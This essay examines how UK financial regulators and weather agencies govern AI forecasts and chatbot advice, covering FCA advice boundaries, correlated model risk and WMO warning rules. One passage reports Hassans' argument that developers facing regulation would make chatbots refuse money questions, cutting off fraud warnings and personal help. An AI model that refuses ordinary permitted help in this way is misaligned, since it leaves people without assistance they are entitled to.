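In the UK, only authorised businesses may give regulated financial advice. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) describes a ladder that rises from education to guidance on a person's options, then targeted support, and finally advice, meaning a personal recommendation. Targeted support has let firms suggest ready-made options to groups of similar customers since April 2026. An authorised adviser must make sure its recommendations are suitable, keep records and give the customer a route to compensation.

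A general-purpose chatbot can go from providing information to making a personal recommendation in one conversation. It might explain what a share fund is, forecast that shares will rise, ask about the user's income and pension, and then recommend moving half the pension into the fund. The FCA's published position is that users of general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, but accepts that there are real legal complications, including whether a developer that never set out to give financial advice is doing so "by way of business".

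Mills recommended that the FCA begin reviewing how people use these chatbots for savings, investments, pensions and debt within three to six months, but he did not recommend extending regulation to them now. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said that ongoing personal recommendations that adapt over time may start to look like regulated advice. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that the regulatory boundary might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

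For now, the FCA wants AI companies to add clear and consistent disclaimers. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said only 40% of people who use AI for advice realise they have no recourse if something goes wrong. Many users could therefore learn something new from a disclaimer about compensation, whereas most of the young investors in the FCA's survey already knew that AI makes mistakes. There is no good evidence yet that knowing they lack this protection would make people check a forecast or invest less money based on it.

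Regulating every chatbot as an adviser could also do harm. Hassans argues that developers would probably respond by making chatbots refuse questions about money. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to Mills, so many people would be left with no personal help. They would also lose a source of warnings about fraud, which chatbots were better at giving than people in Powdthavee's experiment. The present boundary is still a poor guide to risk, because it depends on who is speaking and how personal the recommendation is, regardless of how careful or accurate it is. Even a wildly inaccurate share forecast can fall outside it.

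The FCA is firmer about AI agents that make payments or give financial advice. In November 2026 it told technology companies that they may need authorisation for such agents. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it. Regulated firms remain responsible for complying with the rules even when another company supplies the AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

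### Many firms, one model

A firm can follow all these rules and still add to a risk that no firm can see on its own. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make markets more correlated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in 2025. Mills adds that shared models and suppliers could lead to herding, and that a fault in a widely used model could spread quickly.

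Suppose ten banks each use a model with a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five of the models fail badly in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten banks use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 20. Even careful validators at each bank would find the same 5% risk in both cases.

The US guidance recommends looking at the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, but only within each bank. The FCA expects firms to plan for the failure of a supplier or a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Such a plan protects a firm more against an outage than against a wrong forecast that other firms share, because the fallback model may have learned from the same data. Mills therefore wants the FCA to monitor patterns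 across firms. The UK also has a regime for overseeing suppliers that the financial system depends on, and Freshfields notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged the government to include major AI companies.

If one model were clearly the best, forcing banks to use different models would leave some of them with worse forecasts, but it would make the whole system less likely to fail at once.

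### Who may issue a weather warning

The rules for weather services are different and mostly concern who speaks to the public. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, holds that national weather services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings. In a call published in November 2025, it stressed their "single official and authoritative voice" (WMO, 2025). If an app and the national service give opposite advice about a hurricane, some people will waste time working out which to believe, and a slightly better forecast from the app may not make up for that.

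The WMO can't enforce this, so the law varies by country. Japan is among the strictest. Its Meteorological Service Act gives the national agency an almost complete monopoly on weather warnings. Private forecasting businesses need the agency's permission and must have certified forecasters make their weather predictions. Requiring a certified forecaster is a form of mandatory expert review and has the same weaknesses. In the United States, private companies can sell their own warnings.

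WMO's *Artificial intelligence* also makes human experts responsible for evaluating AI output, interpreting its uncertainty and considering which local people are most vulnerable. These duties don't require them to change the forecast. Google DeepMind's model beat the official hurricane track forecasts in 2025, so an expert may do more good by working out which neighbourhoods will flood than by adjusting the track.

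The WMO considers physics-based models important for training AI models and for checking whether their results are plausible. In a call to governments, companies and researchers, it said AI must complement existing methods, not replace them, according to Meteorological Technology International. This is guidance and creates no legal duty to keep a physics-based model running. Most AI models still take their starting state from a physics-based system, which is a practical reason to keep one but also makes it a weaker check on the AI models' errors.

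National weather services that can't afford to run large physics-based models may get most of their forecasts from elsewhere. In a WMO pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run a Norwegian AI model locally, compare its forecasts with their existing ones and assess whether it is accurate enough to help with early warnings.

The WMO considers rigorous verification essential before a service puts any AI model into operation. Its experts are developing ways to compare models by accuracy, physical consistency and performance in different regions and events. A trial of about six months, like AICON's in Germany, can reveal common faults, but a once-in-ten-years storm has about a 5% chance of occurring in that time. A service therefore also has to test a new model on past extreme events that the developers left out of its training.

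### Broad principles or specific duties

UK financial regulators rely mainly on broad principles. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, and the Senior Managers Regime requires managers to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run. The chair of the FCA has called this approach critical to keeping pace with AI. Mills counts more than 20 leading models released between the start of his review in late 2025 and July 2026. Detailed rules can go out of date at that speed. For example, a rule requiring an expert to review every forecast may do harm once the model is better than the expert.

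The firms and others who responded to Mills wanted to know how to apply the present system's principles to AI, and did not ask for a different system. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI. National Law Review reports that the FCA found firms that had started using AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them.

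A regulator that judges firms by their customers' outcomes could also punish sound decisions that turned out badly if it investigates only the losses. It therefore needs to look at many forecasts together, including those that turned out well.

Specific duties, such as a requirement that an alert appear within five seconds, make it easier for a firm to know whether it has complied and for a supervisor to check. But a specific duty can also require the wrong thing. A rule that every AI recommendation must come with an explanation could make oversight worse, because explanations sometimes made participants in Bansal and colleagues' study worse at rejecting wrong answers. Making staff justify every override could likewise lead them to accept more bad forecasts.

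A regulator could test such a duty before making it binding. The FCA already lets firms test AI products with its support, and it could test oversight in the same way. For example, it could ask some loan officers to give reasons only when they override a forecast, and others to also give reasons for a random sample of the forecasts they accept. It would plant errors in some forecasts, then count how many of them each group caught and how many sound forecasts each group rejected.
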